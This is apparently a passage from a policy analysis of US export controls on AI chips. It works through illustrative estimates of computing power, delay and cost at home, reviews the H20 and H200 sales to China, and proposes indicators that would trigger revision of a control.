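A government may not need a licence rule to give defenders a head start. On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. This approach doesn't cut off anyone who already relies on a model, but it depends on the company's goodwill, and a competitor could refuse.

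If officials want something firmer, Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical criteria for dangerous models under the 0Y521 class, which it used for the satellite-image software. All developers would then know in advance which models worried the government. A listing in the class lasts a year, longer than the present gap in hacking ability, so the control could expire on schedule without much loss.

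## Combining the estimates into a decision

Once an assessor has estimated each way the target can still get computing power, combining the estimates is mostly addition. All the figures in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a government is considering a control on an AI chip. Without the control, the target would have 100 units of computing power in two years' time. With it, the target would have 62:

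| Source | Units |
|---|---|
| Chips made at home | 30 |
| Smuggled chips | 12 |
| Computing rented abroad | 15 |
| Chips bought before the control | 5 |
| Total | 62 |

The denial share is 38 percent. If the target's computing power would triple each year, the delay is ln(100/62) ÷ ln(3) years, or about five months.

Changing one estimate at a time shows how fragile that result is:

| Case | Units | Denial share | Delay |
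|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 62 | 38% | 5 months |
| A second rule cuts rented computing to 5 units | 52 | 48% | 7 months |
| A foreign supplier backfills 25 units | 87 | 13% | 1.5 months |

The sources also affect one another. If customers who lose 10 units of rented computing get half of it back from smugglers, the delay is six months instead of seven. Backfill, however, reduces smuggling, because few buyers will pay a smuggler's premium for something they can order legally. If the 25 units of backfill end the smuggling, the target has 75 units and the delay is about three months.

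### Which estimate matters most

A unit of computing power counts the same wherever it comes from, so the estimates that matter most are the ones that could be wrong by the largest amount. The next table shows the effect of varying each estimate across a plausible range while keeping the others at their original values. The range for smuggling has roughly the same proportions as the range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

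| Estimate | Original value | Range | Delay across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power without the control | 100 | 80 to 130 | 2.8 to 8.1 months |
| Made at home | 30 | 24 to 38 | 6.3 to 3.9 months |
| Smuggled | 12 | 5 to 29 | 6.5 to 2.6 months |
| Rented abroad | 15 | 5 to 20 | 7.1 to 4.4 months |
| Bought before the control | 5 | 3 to 8 | 5.6 to 4.7 months |
| Backfill | 0 | 0 to 25 | 5.2 to 1.5 months |
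| Yearly growth | 3 times | 2 to 4 times | 8.3 to 4.1 months |

The estimate of how much computing power would be available without the control affects the decision most, and more research may not make it much more precise. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against relying on anecdotes to judge what would have happened without a control.

Backfill matters most for the decision because it produces the shortest delay in the table, and officials can learn a lot about it from other supplier governments before they act. Spending a month asking those governments would probably be more useful than spending it refining the estimate of old stock.

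The assessor should then combine the ranges. Taking the worst value for every source gives 120 units, more than the target would have had without the control, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough method is to square the distance from each original value to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. For the four sources in the original total, this gives a range of 48 to 82 units, or a delay of about two to eight months. With 25 units of backfill, the delay is zero to three and a half months. These ranges still assume threefold growth and 100 units without the control, so the assessor should repeat the calculation with other values for both.

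Averages can mislead when the outcome depends mostly on one government's choice. In the earlier example of three supplier countries, there was a 51 percent chance that all of them would join. If a single holdout would sell the full 25 units, the average delay is about 3.4 months. A minister should see the two likely outcomes as well, which are a delay of about five months if all three join and about one and a half if one does not.

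Stolen model files add no computing power, so theft does not change the 62 units. But if the control is meant to delay a capability that the target could get by stealing a model, a theft could end the delay early. If the annual chance of a useful theft is 20 percent, the chance of one within the five months is 9 percent, and the average delay falls only from 5.2 to 5.0 months. If the annual chance is 50 percent, the average delay falls to 4.5 months.

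### What a control costs at home

The second factor in section 1758 of ECRA is the effect of export controls on a technology's development in the United States. Lost sales are relevant to that factor mainly if they reduce research.

The most thorough study of what controls cost American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS added to the Entity List or two similar lists. The researchers collected these additions by hand and matched them to a database of business relationships. Their share-price sample covers 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. For revenue and jobs, they compared the suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

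After a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5 percent beyond what general market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all of them. Revenue, profitability, employment and bank lending also fell, but capital spending did not do so significantly.

The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries within three years. They also became wary of Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with customers in China and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. The listed firms found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not cover.

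The $130 billion is the value investors put on all the profits they expected the suppliers to lose, added up over more than a decade of listings. If investors pay about 20 times a company's yearly profit for its shares, that is roughly $6.5 billion of profit a year. The $130 billion leaves out firms whose own customers BIS had not listed, though they may suffer too. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli) found that managers of mutual funds holding the affected shares responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

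The study measured the listing of particular customers from 2010 onwards, although CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the losses as following the controls of October 2022. The study did not measure a chip threshold, which blocks one kind of product for every customer in a country. An assessor can use the result as evidence that suppliers struggle to replace lost customers, but should not apply the 2.5 percent figure to a chip rule.

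Evidence on research spending suggests the opposite. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls raised their research spending by 68 percent, compared with 27 percent for the others. After the Huawei listing in 2019, both groups raised spending by about 30 percent, and patent filings rose more at the affected companies.

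This does not show that the controls were harmless. CSIS suggests that one explanation for the difference is that the 2022 rules covered the products that the AI boom made most profitable. Without the controls, the 68 percent might have been higher. CSIS also chose companies that were in a leading share index in September 2024, so it could have missed any that had shrunk too much to stay in the index. *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton 2026), an undergraduate thesis, found no significant effect on research spending either, though it could have missed a real one.

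The two sets of findings are compatible. Losing a customer hurts a company's profits, but if other customers are waiting to buy its products, the company can still spend more on research. Export controls should therefore harm innovation more in a slump.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, estimates larger losses. It models what would happen if US chip companies lost some or all of their Chinese sales. Losing all of them would cost the companies about $77 billion a year in revenue and $14 billion in research. Losing a quarter would cost them $19 billion in revenue and about $3 billion in research.

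These are hypothetical cases, and full decoupling goes far beyond a control on AI chips. ITIF also assumes that companies always spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, and it doesn't account for companies selling the chips to other buyers. It assigns most of the lost sales to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan because it assumes Washington doesn't use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Washington does use the rule for AI chips, so foreign companies would gain less than ITIF estimates.

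The effect on Nvidia's research budget depends heavily on how many of the chips it can sell elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented computing could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that demand for newer chips would protect overall revenue. If Nvidia spent 17.7 percent of its revenue on research, the share ITIF uses, the full loss would cut its research spending by $8 billion to $11 billion. If it sold three quarters of the chips elsewhere, the cut would be $2 billion to $3 billion.

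An assessor can measure both this cost and the benefit in time. In ITIF's case of a 25 percent loss, US chip companies' research falls by about 6 percent. If American progress slowed in proportion, it would lose about three weeks a year. At that rate, delaying the target by five months would outweigh the lost progress for about seven years, while a delay of a month and a half would do so for only about two. Progress doesn't track research spending this closely, but the comparison shows why a weak control can reduce the lead it is meant to protect.

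### What to do when the estimate is poor

A delay of six weeks rarely justifies a control as drafted, but officials can often improve the draft. Which change will help depends on where the computing power is coming from.

If foreign firms make a good substitute for only some of the listed chips, BIS can narrow the entry. Suppose all 25 units of backfill replace a weaker version of the chip. Taking that version off the list leaves the target with the same 87 units, so the control delays it just as much, but American firms can now compete for those sales, which lowers the control's cost at home.

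Waiting for allies is better if the holdout is likely to join soon. The target will use the wait to stock up, so the assessor should compare those extra purchases with the backfill that waiting would prevent. If the target buys 15 extra units during the wait, it ends up with 77 and the control delays it by nearly three months, about twice as long as if Washington had acted alone. If it buys 25, waiting gains nothing. This is a good reason to keep the talks quiet and short.

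A third option is to control a scarcer input. Suppose that 12 of the 30 home-made units depend on imported memory. Blocking that memory would reduce the target's total from 62 to 50 units and lengthen the delay from five months to seven and a half. That is a slightly larger gain than from cutting rented computing by two thirds, and BIS might need to watch only three memory makers instead of hundreds of data centres. But the memory makers' governments would have to cooperate, or BIS would have to rely on the FDPR.

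Officials who think a control will work now but not for long can give it an expiry date. In the example, suppose the control provokes so much investment that the target's computing power quadruples each year instead of tripling. After about 20 months, the target would have as much computing power as it would have had without the control. An 18-month expiry date would force officials to look at the evidence before that happens. BIS's temporary 0Y521 class already works roughly this way.

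Expiry dates have drawbacks. Buyers can postpone orders until the control lapses, and a partner government may not want to pass a law to match a rule that could soon disappear. A date can also become a bargaining deadline, as it has with the suspended affiliates rule. An expiry date therefore suits an untested control by one country better than an agreement that took years to negotiate. A published review that leaves the rule in force would do less damage to such an agreement.

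If none of these changes helps, the government can allow the sale and try to win market share, as Cremean recommends for items that are already widely available. The United States tried this with two chips that were not widely available, Nvidia's H20 and H200.

### Selling China the H20 and H200

When the US government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In August the government agreed to license the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

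The H200 was a bigger concession. It has more than six times the H20's TPP, and the administration asked for 25 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the change, later called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

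The argument for allowing sales to China is that they pay for American research and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the same case for the H20, saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology.

Opponents wanted to keep Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Every H200 that China received would add to its computing power immediately, while any harm to Huawei would take years to appear. Opponents could also point out that Chinese AI companies were short of the kind of chip on offer.

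BIS tried to protect American buyers by requiring exporters to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. But the results of case-by-case review depend on the people doing it. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). An assessor should ask what officials want from a review before assuming that they will refuse many applications.

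Beijing ended up stricter than Washington, which approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. China let in the first chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

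By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to people who spoke to Reuters for AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month, Kress said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

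These numbers are hard to reconcile. Even at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. The Hong Kong figure may be too high, or it may include chips from earlier quarters or other sellers.

If the figure is right, the Hong Kong chips would add about 21 percent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese organisations can use. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster points out, so the chips have already crossed the border that BIS polices, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time.

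Chinese companies were much keener on a weaker product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the cards need no licence, each must have a TPP below 4,800, so 3 million of them would have the computing power of at most about 910,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips to equal 880,000 H100s. The true figure for the cards may be much lower, and companies don't always take delivery of everything they order. Even so, the cards may have added more to China's computing power than the H200 did, although few people in Washington were arguing about them.

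The experiment suggests that allowing H200 sales may not win American companies much market share. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). That would give China American chips for the job its own chips do worst, while Huawei kept the customers it could serve. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI chips would rise to 50 percent in 2026.

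This is strong evidence against the idea that Washington can hold back Huawei just by allowing sales, because the target's government also decides what its companies buy. The opponents' worst fears did not come true either, because so few H200s reached the mainland. Huang's best evidence is the order for graphics cards, which suggests Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products when Beijing doesn't stop them. The United States could get some of the benefits of market share by selling chips much weaker than the H200.

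An assessor could have predicted Beijing's reluctance. The H20 had already met the same resistance, and before BIS published its rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was rejecting the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Before allowing a sale meant to win market share, officials should find out how many chips the target's government will admit and which domestic products they would replace. If it will admit only a few and they would replace no domestic products, the sale will bring in some revenue but won't weaken a competitor.

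A government can't get chips back after they are sold, but it can refuse a sale now and allow it a year later, at the risk that some customers may have moved to a rival by then. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this favours starting with a small number of licences and watching what the buyers do.

### What to watch after adoption

Before adopting a control, officials should decide what would make them change it. Otherwise they can explain away each disappointing number. CSIS recommends that governments regularly analyse the economic effects of their controls, and they could check the computing estimates at the same time.

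The overall trigger for revising the control depends on its purpose. Suppose the delay is useful only if it lasts at least three months. With threefold annual growth, the target must have no more than 100 ÷ 3^0.25, or about 76 units. The forecast was 62, so the target can gain another 14 units from any combination of sources before the control needs revision.

Officials won't know the total until long after the chips are in use, so they also need earlier signs. The readings below are illustrative and continue the same example.

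| What to watch | Forecast | Reading that should trigger revision | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's output of finished chips | 30 units | On course for more than 38 in two successive quarters | Control a scarcer input |
| Comparable chips from other countries | None | Orders for more than 5 units | Press the supplier's government or narrow the entry |
| Black-market price | Twice the legal price | Below 1.5 times while demand is growing | Inspect more shipments and resellers |
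| Computing rented abroad | 15 units | More than 20 | Refuse more licences or lower the threshold |
| New chips just below the limit | None | Orders for more than 5 units | Redraw the threshold |
| Licensed sales of the controlled chip | None | Approvals for more than 5 units | Change the review policy |
| Research at affected US firms | Grows as fast as at similar firms | Grows more slowly for a year | Narrow the entry |

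Each of these can mislead if officials look at it alone. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That suggests a shortage, but a boom in demand could have raised the price even if smuggling was growing. A fall in the price is more informative when demand is strong, because the most likely cause is that more chips are getting through.

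Sales of chips just below the limit deserve more attention than they usually get, because exporting them requires no licence. Sellers know about large orders months before delivery, so BIS could require companies to report any order from the target country above a set total TPP, even if no single chip needs a licence. Under such a rule, BIS would have learned of the order for 3 million graphics cards in time to act.

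If the total passes 76 units, officials should find out which source is responsible before they tighten anything. More inspections may help if the extra units are smuggled. If they come from the target's own factories and no scarce input is left to control, tougher enforcement will mostly add to the cost at home, and BIS should drop the control.
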